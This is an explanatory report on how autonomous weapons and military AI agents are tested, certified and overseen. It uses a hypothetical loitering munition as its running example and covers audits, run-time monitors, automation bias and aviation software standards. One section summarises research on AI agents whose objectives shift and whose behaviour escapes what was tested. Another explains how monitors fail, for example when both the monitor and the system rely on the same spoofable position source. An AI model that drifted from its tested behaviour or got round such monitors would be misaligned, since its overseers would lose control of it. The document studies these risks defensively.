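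Testers also have to judge whether the test data are adequate. The manual suggests measuring how much they differ from the training data and checking whether they contain the same combinations of features as the expected battlefield. The second check applies combinatorial coverage to a data set. For example, a set might include harvesters and pictures taken in low sun, but no harvester in low sun.

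Testers also assess how well users can predict and interpret the weapon's actions, including when it leaves the conditions in which it performs as expected. They check whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Nobody can react once the example munition is in flight, so prediction before launch matters most. Testers could describe twenty search areas to operators, ask what the munition would attack in each, and compare their answers with what it attacks.

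The Department of Defense also asks testers to record how often a system performs tasks it was not supposed to, and to evaluate the consequences of its errors. Evaluating consequences is especially important for a weapon, since attacking an empty tractor and attacking a crowded bus both count as one false alarm in the precision figure. The manual does not set a general pass mark for any of these measures, so each programme's requirements define the scores its model has to reach.

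The December 2024 version of the manual concentrates on *supervised learning*, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the munition's classifier does. It excludes generative AI and *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns by trial and error. A drone that learned evasive manoeuvres by trial and error would still need testing under Directive 3000.09, but the manual's procedures would not cover it.

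### Approval for use, and testing afterwards

Three officials review the finished weapon before armed forces may field it. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the other two are the same as in the earlier review. They now look for demonstrated results instead of plans. Tests must cover realistic conditions and possible enemy action, a full legal review must be complete, and training must explain the limits of the weapon's autonomy. The Department of Defense also requires a monitoring system that can detect changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use.

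Engineers must also be able to reprogram the weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour. This conflicts with the need for test evidence, because a fast correction leaves little time to check whether it has introduced a new fault. The directive therefore requires tests after any change to confirm that critical safety features still work, using automated tools where feasible.

How much more testing a change needs depends partly on the weapon's *operating states*. The example munition might have the states "searching", "tracking" and "diving", and a *state transition matrix* that lists which state can follow which. If engineers changed the matrix to let the munition abandon a dive and return to searching, the director of operational testing could require a new operational test of the whole weapon.

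This approach suits conventional software better than a learned classifier. Retraining the classifier on pictures from a new country could change which vehicles the munition attacks without changing the order in which it searches, tracks and dives, so testers who looked only for new states or transitions would miss the difference. The directive requires suitable testing of any change, but someone has to decide which tests are suitable.

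The senior officials must review the weapon again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those they approved. The directive does not quantify "substantially", so each monthly update to a munition used in war might look minor even if the twelfth version behaved very differently from the first.

### British and Australian practice

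Britain's main policy, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), applies to military AI in general, not just weapons. Whether a weapon needs the American senior review depends on whether a person selects the target, so a semi-autonomous munition with a learned classifier would not need it. The British policy would cover the same munition because it uses AI.

The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025) also describes an AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which the ministry set up in 2021 to advise on, scrutinise and challenge its AI principles and policies. The panel can only advise, whereas the three American officials can refuse approval.

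Australia described its approach in a 2019 working paper for the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its "system of control" adds restrictions in stages, from design and testing through operator training to the orders for a particular mission. Gaps in the test evidence can lead to restrictions on use. If testers had tried the example munition only in desert, a commander could forbid its use over farmland.

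Additional Protocol I requires Britain and Australia to review new weapons, but not the United States, which is not a party to it. Treaty membership does not show how thoroughly any of the three countries tests a particular weapon.

### The 2026 audit

The best recent evidence on American practice comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report of 14 October 2026 examined ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically while others process surveillance or support tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* describes the answers from officials who worked on them:

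- Officials on six of the ten projects said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment.
- On four projects, the requirements did not align with the department's six "tenets" for responsible AI.
- On three, officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

The first answer is not necessarily bad news, since a team that looks for risks should find some. The other two are more worrying. Testers check a system against its requirements, so if the requirements omit something important, the tests may too. And if nobody monitors a weapon in service, its users may not notice that battlefield conditions have drifted from the test conditions.

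The audit does not show that anyone broke Directive 3000.09. The tenets come from a 2021 memorandum, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told reporters that they were not binding instructions. Some projects were at an early stage, and most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. The audit covered only ten of more than 300 AI projects. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* describes the ten as selected use cases, so they were probably not a random sample. Even if they were, three projects out of ten would be compatible with a true share from about 7% to 65%.

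The GAO also found few people available to help. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the department's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete. A council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. During that gap, four parts of the department had problems that they thought more collaboration could have eased. The department accepted the GAO's recommendations to address the staffing shortage and give the council a charter, but according to KJZZ it had done neither by 22 October.

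Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, linked testing to the policy on human judgment. He told Military Times that people can exercise appropriate judgment over a military AI system only if they understand its operating boundaries, and that this understanding requires rigorous testing and training.

### Fewer testers and faster approvals

The Pentagon has also cut staff at the office that oversees operational testing. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its previous size. He argued that some of its work was redundant.

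The armed services run operational tests through their own organisations, so the cut did not remove the testers. But under Directive 3000.09 the office sets standards for realistic tests, approves test plans for major programmes, and evaluates whether the results give sufficient confidence. Fewer people now do this work, while the number of autonomous weapons grows. It is hard to tell from staff numbers alone whether the tests have become weaker.

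In a January 2026 speech that KJZZ quotes, Hegseth made a general case for moving faster. He complained of staffing and committee cycles that last months or years, and argued that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment".

Hegseth's guidance on counter-drone weapons applies this thinking to approvals. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes it as an attempt to reform the department's lengthy approval processes for buying and fielding these weapons. A base without them is exposed to attack during the delay.

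Armed forces can shorten approvals by reusing another service's safety review or by granting interim approval while tests continue. Reuse makes sense if the second service will use the same weapon in similar conditions. A review of a gun at a desert outpost would be less useful for assessing the same gun beside a busy airport, where the main danger might be to airliners. Interim approval is easier to justify if it has an expiry date and limits where the weapon can be used. Safety reviews matter more for counter-drone weapons than for most others because many counter-drone weapons probably qualify for the exemption from senior review.

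Hegseth also created Project Agincourt on 30 September 2026 to prepare a separate command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, one organisation is to handle technology and developmental testing, while a joint task force handles operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate proposal would similarly give a new command its own operational test authority.

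Combining testing with deployment could make the tests more realistic, because the troops who will use the weapon would take part. It could also create a conflict of interest, because a commander who needs 5,000 munitions by spring has more reason than an outside test office to accept a marginal result.

The White House order set a deadline of 3 September 2026 for updating Directive 3000.09, but no new version seems to have become public by late 2026, so it is unclear how the update will affect the testing rules. Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the order calls for the adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command. That aim is compatible with either stricter or looser testing.

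Congress should learn of any revision to the directive, even if the public does not. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* explains that the defence secretary must notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing it and give the reasons. A separate law requires an annual report to the committees, until the end of 2029, on which lethal autonomous weapons the United States has approved and deployed.

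### AI agents in command systems

The example munition performs one narrow task with fixed software. Armed forces are also buying *AI agents*, which pursue a goal over many steps, choose their own sources and tools, and may retain information from earlier work. In June 2026 the US department announced Agent Network, whose agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The department promised rigorous testing, but such agents generally use generative AI, which the 2024 operational test manual excluded.

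Richard and colleagues studied whether current methods could support such promises. Their August 2026 paper concerns command and control systems, which help headquarters to plan and direct operations, and it does not assess munitions. From the 240 testing practices in their review, they identified eight assumptions that established methods make about the system under test. They argue that agents weaken all eight:

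| Assumption | How an AI agent can weaken it |
|---|---|
| Its possible behaviour has known bounds | It works out its own route to a goal |
| Testers can specify its inputs | It chooses which sources to consult |
| Its connections to other systems are fixed | It picks new tools, or further agents join after certification |
| Its behaviour is repeatable | A small difference at one step affects every later step |
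| Test evidence stays current | Its stored memory changes without a software update |
| Its objectives are stable | Its objectives may shift under operational pressure |
| Its parts combine predictably | Several agents give answers that are each valid but conflict |
| People can supervise it | Operators understand it less well and have less time to intervene |

Passing every required test may therefore give little reason to expect an agent to behave the same way in use. Even if the test results are accurate and the safety requirements sensible, Richard and colleagues see a weakness in the argument that connects them, because the agent in the headquarters may no longer resemble the agent that was tested.

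They think some narrower claims can still be supported if the methods for testing them mature. For example, the developers of an agent that plans supply routes could claim that it works adequately within a *bounded mission envelope*, such as one region and a fixed set of data sources, rather than that it plans well everywhere.

Testers could also judge the agent's whole sequence of steps, which Richard and colleagues call *trajectory-grounded correctness*. An agent that consulted last month's map might still recommend a safe road, but only by luck. A test that checked only the final answer would miss the error.

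Testers could make a third claim, about how much the agent's recommendations vary between runs. If they gave it the same problem 200 times and it recommended the same route 188 times, they could report that figure and examine the other 12 runs. A commander would then know how much the advice depends on chance, though not whether the usual route was the best one.

Richard and colleagues derive ten such claims, covering the first seven assumptions in the table. They do not assess the eighth, human supervision, because it requires experiments with operators. That leaves a large gap, since human oversight is one of the main safeguards governments promise for these systems. They also propose gathering some of the evidence after an agent enters service, so that commanders keep revisiting the decision to use it as monitoring data arrive.

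Most of these problems are milder for the example munition because it has no memory between flights, its sensors are fixed, and nothing joins it after launch. A swarm that shared information and divided up targets would be harder to test. If one munition wrongly labelled a bus as armoured and passed that label to the others, several could attack the bus even though each had followed its rules.

The paper also claims that developers can write some limits as *executable constraints*, rules that software enforces while the system runs. Such a rule might stop a planning agent from sending an order without an officer's approval. The idea applies fairly directly to munitions, where a rule might stop a munition from arming its warhead outside the search area. Testers can examine a rule like this separately, without predicting everything the rest of the system might do.

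## Limits and safeguards built into the weapon

If a weapon can encounter more situations than anyone can test, its designers can limit the situations in which it may act. They can also add simple parts that stop it when it breaks a rule, or give a person a way to intervene.

### Limits on area, time, targets and attacks

The example munition's twelve test factors, with five values each, gave 244,140,625 combinations. Suppose an army approves the munition only for open desert closed to civilian traffic, for half an hour around midday in a dry summer, and against objects at least six metres long. Each limit removes some values:

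| Limit | Values that remain | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|
| None | Five for every factor | 244,140,625 |
| Area: closed desert | Terrain 1, civilian traffic 2 | 19,531,250 |
| Time: dry summer midday | Season 1, sun height 1, rain or snow 1, cloud 2 | 62,500 |
| Target: at least six metres long | Vehicle type 3 | 37,500 |

At one run a minute, the remaining combinations would take 26 days instead of 464 years.

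The target limit differs from the other two because an order to attack only tanks does not remove tractors from the scene. It reduces the testing needed only if a simple check rejects other objects before they reach the classifier. Here a length measurement rejects cars and vans, but lorries, armoured vehicles and farm machines such as combine harvesters still pass. The Harpy drone has a stronger limit of this kind because it targets air-defence radars, which civilians rarely operate.

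Flying height, viewing angle, smoke, camouflage and jamming can still take all their values. Designers could fix the height, which would cut the total to 7,500. But the enemy controls much of the smoke, camouflage and jamming, so these limits protect much less against deliberate deception than against ordinary variation.

A time limit also makes the operator's information less likely to go out of date during the flight. If civilian vehicles enter the search area at random, once every two hours on average, there is a 22% chance that at least one arrives during a thirty-minute flight. The chance is about 4% for a five-minute flight, but the munition then has much less time to find a tank.

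Limiting the number of attacks a weapon can make reduces the sequences of events that testers have to cover. A drone with four warheads, for example, might make its second attack among smoke, wreckage and people running to help the wounded. The example munition has one warhead, so the useful limit is on how many munitions an army launches at once. In the earlier example, 200 munitions met the same unfamiliar vehicle and one fault caused 200 wrong attacks. If the army had launched ten and checked what they hit before sending the rest, the fault would have caused ten wrong attacks. Checking requires someone to see the results quickly, which is difficult under the jamming that makes armies want autonomous weapons.

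All these limits make a weapon less useful. An army defending farmland may not use a munition approved only for desert, but a commander who is losing a battle might use it anyway. Designers can therefore build some of the limits into the weapon.

### How a run-time monitor works

A *run-time monitor* is a simple, separately checked component that observes a complex one in operation and can block or end its action. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual design, the *Simplex architecture*. A *primary controller* does the main job and may be too complex to verify fully. A *backup controller* can carry out a simple safe manoeuvre. The monitor checks for an approaching safety violation, and *decision logic* selects which controller's commands to pass on.

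In the example munition, the cycle could run many times a second:

1. The main software issues a command, such as flying east towards a warm object.
2. The monitor reads position, speed, heading and remaining time from the navigation unit and the clock. It does not use the camera image.
3. It predicts whether the munition could still turn back before the edge of its search area if it obeyed the command.
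4. If so, the decision logic passes the command on unchanged.
5. If not, the decision logic keeps the warhead unarmed and switches to the backup controller, which turns the munition back towards the centre.

The prediction in step 3 is necessary because a system can be within its limits but already unable to stay within them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a wall at 100 miles per hour from two feet away. The car has not yet hit the wall, but no controller can prevent the collision.

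If a munition is flying straight at the boundary, the monitor has to intervene at least *v*²/*a* + *vt* + *e* from the boundary, where *v* is speed, *a* is the sideways acceleration in a turn, *t* is the delay before the turn starts and *e* is the possible position error. At 30 metres per second, with an acceleration of 10 metres per second squared, a half-second delay and a 20-metre error, this distance is 90 + 15 + 20 = 125 metres.

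Engineers could forbid the munition from entering the outer 125 metres of the search area. That rule is easy to verify, but it would exclude about 10% of the area. Alternatively, the monitor could simulate the turn continuously and intervene only when the predicted path crosses the boundary. The munition could then fly along the edge, but the monitor would need more computing power and an accurate model of how the munition turns in wind.

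The designers also have to decide when the main software regains control. If it regained control immediately, it might steer towards the same object outside the area again, and the two controllers would keep alternating. A *latched* design avoids this by leaving the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as the munition being 500 metres inside the boundary.

ASTM International's standard for this architecture in unmanned aircraft, ASTM F3269, allows for several backup manoeuvres, which can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an experimental system that deals with the most critical danger first, so it might leave its permitted area to avoid hitting the ground. For a munition, that order of priority would be acceptable only if the warhead stayed unarmed outside the area.

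Engineers do not have to verify a monitor again when they change the primary controller, which is a large advantage when software changes often. After a monthly update to the classifier, for example, the evidence that the munition stays in its area would still hold, but the evidence about which vehicles it attacks would not.

The backup controller does not necessarily need advance proof either. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace that proof. In one of their case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

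Monitors can also enforce approved operating conditions. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) describes a proposal for naval aircraft in which a monitor predicts the aircraft's future state. If the aircraft would leave the conditions cleared for autonomous behaviour, guidance switches to fixed, predictable rules. Similarly, if the example munition had been tested only in dry weather, it could break off its search when it detected rain.

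Tests on real hardware are encouraging but limited. In the space-debris study that Farrell and colleagues describe, run-time monitors detected faults that the researchers had deliberately introduced, so the test did not show whether monitors would catch faults that nobody had anticipated. Hobbs and colleagues also caution that a monitor adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for a cyberattack, so designers should not use one where a simple controller would be enough.

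### The record of automatic ground-collision avoidance

The best operational evidence comes from the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on F-16 fighters in late 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

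In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor radioed him three times to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, an undated page from the company that helped develop the system, lists 12 F-16s and 13 pilots saved. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably because it is older. DefenceTalk reports that the Air Force had 34 F-16 crashes of the kind the system is meant to prevent between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. The system's benefit seems real and large, but these figures do not measure it precisely because they cover different periods and do not account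 for hours flown.

Counting a "save" also requires a judgement about what would otherwise have happened, which is harder when the pilot might have pulled up a moment later than when the pilot was unconscious. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) reports that Auto GCAS activated in three incidents involving another fighter, the F-22, between 2016 and 2021. The Air Force Safety Center counted all three as saves, but Lockheed Martin's development group considered only one definite. The laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes seems to be an estimate rather than an observed result.

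The designers of Auto GCAS put preventing collisions third in their list of requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, for example, and the pilot can override it. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably cause pilots to turn it off.

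In 1995, researchers studied how late the system could wait by having pilots fly towards the ground at various angles and speeds and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. They concluded that an activation would not be a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

An F-16 crash in South Korea in May 2023 showed that a built-in safeguard can fail. The aircraft partly lost electrical power 11 seconds after take-off, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024). In less than 30 seconds, its inertial navigation and its automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) had both failed. The U.S. Air Force investigation found that the instruments showed a false horizon without any failure warning. The pilot became disoriented in cloud and ejected safely at 710 feet.

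This was a common-cause failure, since one fault disabled both the pilot's instruments and the system meant to protect against the pilot's errors. The example munition would have the same weakness if its monitor got its position from the same satellite receiver as the main software. False satellite signals would give both the wrong position, so the monitor would report no violation. A second position estimate, perhaps from comparing the ground below with stored images, would make this less likely.

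### What a monitor cannot check

Auto GCAS can work because the Air Force has a map of the ground, but nobody has an equivalent map of civilians. A monitor can enforce "do not attack outside this square" or "do not attack after 14:30" because it can check position with a navigation unit and time with a clock. It can also enforce a list of protected places, such as hospitals, if someone has entered the right coordinates.

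A rule against attacking ambulances is harder to enforce because ambulances move, so the monitor would need its own classifier to recognise them, and that classifier could also be wrong. No monitor can enforce a rule against attacking civilians if the weapon's sensors cannot distinguish a farmer from a fighter. A monitor can therefore confine mistaken attacks to the chosen area and time, but within those limits the munition still depends on its classifier.

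### A stricter threshold

Designers can make the classifier more cautious by raising the score it needs for an attack. Take the earlier case of 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are armoured, and suppose that a stricter setting detects 70% of armoured vehicles and misclassifies 0.05% of the others:

| Setting | Right attacks | Wrong attacks | Armoured vehicles missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (95% and 1%) | 9.5 | 9.9 | 0.5 |
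| Stricter (70% and 0.05%) | 7 | 0.5 | 3 |

Wrong attacks fall from about half of all attacks to about one in 15. Testers could plausibly check the new error rate, since classifying about 6,000 representative pictures of other vehicles without a mistake would support it at 95% confidence.

In exchange, the munitions miss three armoured vehicles instead of an average of 0.5, and each of those vehicles may go on to kill soldiers or civilians. An army could send a second batch of munitions. If each look at a vehicle were independent, two searches would find 91% of the armoured vehicles and still cause only about one wrong attack. But the classifier probably missed the best-camouflaged vehicles the first time and would tend to miss them again.

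The right threshold depends on where the army uses the munition. In this example, the stricter threshold gives up 2.5 correct attacks to avoid 9.4 wrong ones, which most commanders should accept. Against a large column, with 500 armoured vehicles among the 1,000, it would give up 125 correct attacks to avoid fewer than five wrong ones. A commander might reasonably choose the looser threshold there, at least if the wrong attacks would hit military lorries rather than buses. A fixed threshold can't suit both cases, but if the threshold is adjustable, a commander under pressure could lower it in the wrong place.

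Engineers also want the munition not to attack when its classification is uncertain. One common method trains several networks and treats disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. This helps with blurred or ambiguous pictures of objects that appeared in training, but is less dependable with unfamiliar objects. If none of the training pictures contained a combine harvester, five networks might all wrongly classify one as a target, with scores between 0.91 and 0.95. They would agree closely because they were trained on the same incomplete set of pictures.

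Another method measures how much a new picture differs from the training data and rejects it if the difference exceeds a set limit. Choosing that limit involves the same trade-off. A strict limit would reject the harvester, but also a tank under a new kind of netting, so an enemy could protect tanks by making them look unusual. Testers can measure how well the filter rejects the unfamiliar objects they have collected, but not how well it will reject objects nobody thought to collect.

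### Fuzes, aborts and the safe default

Weapons designers have long used interlocks to prevent accidental explosions. The US military standard MIL-STD-1316 requires a fuze, the device that sets off a warhead, to have at least two independent safety features. A different physical condition must release each feature, and at least one of these conditions must occur after launch begins. The fuze of the example munition might require the jolt of the launcher and then several seconds of fast airflow, so dropping its crate would not arm it. If each feature failed once in 1,000 times, and the failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million times. Nuclear weapons use a stricter version of this approach.

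Fuze interlocks mainly protect the people who store, carry and launch a weapon. They don't protect a farmer whose harvester scores 0.93, because by then the munition has launched and flown normally. Designers could add an interlock that requires the munition to be inside its search area, but this would prevent only wrong attacks outside that area.

If the munition finds no target in thirty minutes, it needs a safe way to end the flight. It could return and land, which requires enough battery and a clear route. It could *self-destruct* in the air, which scatters fragments over anyone below. Or it could *self-neutralise*, permanently disabling its fuze, and come down in a place chosen before launch. The munition would still contain explosive, and a child might pick it up, but it would be much less likely to go off.

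Aborting an attack gets harder as the munition approaches its target. Suppose it dives at 45 degrees and 50 metres per second, and can pull up at about three times the force of gravity. It loses about 24 metres of height in the pull-up and another 7 during a reaction time of 0.2 seconds. Below about 31 metres, or 0.9 seconds before impact, it can no longer pull up in time. It could still disarm its warhead but not avoid hitting a person who ran into its path.

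In most of these cases the safe default is not to attack, since the munition then kills nobody. The enemy tank may kill someone later, but commanders usually have other ways to stop it. A weapon that defends a ship often has no such default, because a missile it fails to shoot down may hit within seconds.

As a rough example, suppose a ship's computer tracks an object with a 5% chance of being a missile that would kill 40 sailors and a 95% chance of being a friendly jet with a crew of two. Holding fire would lead to an expected 2 deaths, and firing would lead to 1.9 if every shot is fatal. If the alternative to a missile is an airliner with 150 people on board, the expected deaths from firing rise to 142.5. The safer action depends on probabilities that may not be available to the computer, so engineers cannot simply program the weapon to hold fire when in doubt.

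### The human supervisor

Many governments rely on a person to catch what these safeguards miss. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, distinguish direct control, such as an operator's power to override the machine, from indirect control, which depends on justified trust in how the system will perform. They quote a US delegation's warning that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve strikes exercises little, if any, judgment. A supervisor needs enough time to judge an attack and must be willing to disagree with the machine.

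A human supervisor often has little time to stop an attack. Suppose engineers gave the example munition a video link and an abort button. A dive from 300 metres at 45 degrees takes about 8.5 seconds, and the munition would have to start pulling up at least 0.9 seconds before impact. A one-second delay in each direction on the link would leave the supervisor about 5.6 seconds to notice a mistake, understand it and press the button. If ten munitions dived at once, a single supervisor would have about half a second for each. The pilots in the 1995 experiment knew what danger to watch for, whereas this supervisor would first have to realise that something was wrong. In the 2016 F-16 incident, the instructor realised that something was wrong but could not make the aircraft recover.

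People may also defer to a machine when they have time to think. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants in a simulated drone task briefly viewed a series of pictures marked as containing enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to recall the mark. A robot agreed or disagreed with each answer at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

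In the first experiment, with 135 participants, people reversed their identification in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but when the robot disagreed, their final answers were right only 53.8% of the time. The robot's advice was random, yet it removed most of their advantage over guessing. People whose first answer was wrong were more likely to change it, so they were not following the robot blindly. Participants had committed to an answer before they heard the robot's, so asking a supervisor to decide first is not enough to prevent this.

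Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to model real military target identification, and the participants never learned whether their answers were right. Experienced operators may do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. Nine of the studies found this bias and four did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task, and the evidence was much weaker when experts performed a task from their own job.

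Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) collected more direct military evidence for *What is Human in Judgment?* by giving a target identification task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets made a first identification, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public in nine countries. This gives some reason for optimism about training, but the cadets were volunteers answering a questionnaire that took about 12 minutes, with no enemy and no fatigue.

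Kahn and colleagues also discuss the opposite error, people rejecting good automated advice. They write that the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes had correctly identified Flight 655 as a civilian airliner and that the crew overruled it. The official investigation does not support this, since Aegis could not identify aircraft types.

Research has also found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. As engineers improve the munition, its supervisor will see fewer mistakes and may become worse at catching those that remain. In the example, the stricter threshold removed about 95% of the wrong attacks. To match that with the original setting, a supervisor would have to stop 19 out of every 20 wrong attacks.

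A better arrangement might hide the classifier's label from the supervisor and allow an attack only if the supervisor independently identifies the same vehicle as a target. If supervisors wrongly approved one in ten of the classifier's mistakes, the 9.9 wrong attacks at the original setting would fall to about one. They might do worse, because a harvester misclassified as a tank may also look like a tank to a supervisor watching a blurred heat image. The arrangement would also make the munition semi-autonomous and require a working radio link for every attack.

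## What aviation safety offers

Nobody can test an airliner's computers in every situation, so before regulators let it carry passengers, they judge the design and how engineers developed it, as well as the test results. Richard and colleagues include aviation among the fields from which armed forces could borrow methods when testing cannot provide enough evidence. How much armed forces can borrow from aviation depends on which parts of its method need the conditions of peacetime air travel.

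### Severity classes and the one-in-a-billion target

The main American guidance is the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates civil aviation in the United States. It describes one acceptable way to meet the safety rules for large aircraft, and manufacturers may propose others. Engineers first list an aircraft's *failure conditions*, the ways in which failures or errors could affect the aircraft or people. They then rank each one by severity, and the worst must be the rarest:

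| Class | Typical effect on people other than the pilots | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A small number of serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

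The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour goes back to British rules for Concorde in the 1960s. Regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of one per 10 million hours for all catastrophic system failures together. Checking the total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 such failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

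One in a billion is a design allowance that nobody has measured and no trial could confirm. The FAA treats such figures as aids to engineering judgement, not as accident-rate goals. A calculated rate below one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

A second rule does not depend on probability. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure seems.

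### The method applied to one function

A hypothetical airliner has a system that pushes its nose down when it is close to a *stall*, in which the wing meets the air too steeply to produce enough lift. Sensors measure the angle at which the wing meets the air, called the *angle of attack*.

Engineers begin with a *functional hazard assessment*, in which they ask what would happen if the function were lost or acted at the wrong time. If the system does not push the nose down when it should, the aircraft may stall and crash. If it pushes when it shouldn't, close to the ground, the pilots may be unable to recover. Both failure conditions are catastrophic.

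In the first case, the aircraft has to approach a stall while the protection is unavailable. An FAA table of accepted probabilities includes a figure of 2.5 per million flight hours for conditions that require a stall warning. If the system is unavailable one time in 10,000 and the two events are independent, they coincide about once in four billion hours, which meets the target. But the same table gives a much higher figure, one flight in 100. With two-hour flights, the system would then miss the target by a factor of 500, so the result of a design analysis can depend heavily on which data the engineers use.

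For the second case, engineers draw a *fault tree*, which starts from the unwanted event and works back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Suppose each sensor gives a falsely high reading once in 100,000 hours:

- With one sensor, the system pushes wrongly once in 100,000 hours. That is 10,000 times too often, and it breaks the single-failure rule.
- With two sensors that must agree, both have to fail during the same two-hour flight. The probability is (2 × 10⁻⁵)² = 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which meets the target.
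- If one sensor fault in 100 affects both sensors, perhaps because a mechanic calibrated both wrongly, the rate rises to 10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is 100 times too high.

Engineers have to search for common causes of failure, which can make several systems fail at once. The FAA's examples include loss of a power supply, faults in sensors that feed more than one system, and errors in requirements or maintenance.

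Hidden faults weaken redundancy too. If one of two sensors sticks at a high reading, the aircraft effectively has a single sensor until someone notices. If the remaining sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, then under the FAA's arithmetic the chance that the other is already stuck can be at most one in 10,000. A sensor that sticks once in 100,000 hours reaches that limit after ten hours, so the aircraft would need to check it about that often, for example before the first flight of each day.

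Engineers can estimate how often sensors will fail from the record of parts already in service. But software does not wear out, and a programming mistake is present from the start. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible or impractical, so it lets manufacturers use *development assurance* instead, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. This work must be more rigorous where a malfunction would do more harm.

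### How DO-178C judges software

The standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published in 2011. It has five levels, from Level A for software whose errors could lead to a catastrophic failure condition to Level E for software with no effect on safety. The stall-protection software would be Level A.

Developers of flight-control software might require it to push the nose down only if both angle-of-attack sensors read above 14 degrees and the flaps are up. They break this into more detailed requirements, write code for each, and record which code serves which requirement. This is called *requirement tracing*. Developers use it to find requirements that have no code, which means a function is missing. They also use it to find code that serves no requirement, which they have to remove or justify because it may do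 something nobody asked for. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that certification also covers abnormal conditions. The tests would therefore include a sensor that sends invalid data.

Testers derive their tests from the requirements and then measure code coverage. The required measure becomes stricter with the level:

- Level C requires *statement coverage*, in which the tests execute every statement.
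- Level B adds *decision coverage*, in which every decision comes out both true and false.
- Level A adds *modified condition/decision coverage*, in which the tests show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

Suppose the software should push the nose down only when sensor 1 and sensor 2 both read high and the flaps are up, but a programmer has written "sensor 1 or sensor 2". The code gives the right answer when all three conditions are true and when all three are false. Those two tests achieve decision coverage without finding the mistake. Level A requires at least four tests, one with all three conditions true and three that each make a different condition false. When only sensor 1 reads low, the faulty code still pushes the nose down, and the test fails.

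DO-178C gives no failure rate for any level, so passing Level A does not mean that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. Regulators infer from a careful process that dangerous errors are unlikely, and the FAA considers the safety that airliners have achieved in service to be acceptable. That record supports the method as a whole, including redundant hardware, trained pilots and regular maintenance, but it doesn't show how much tracing or coverage contributes. The process also checks software against its requirements, so it offers much less protection if the requirements are wrong.

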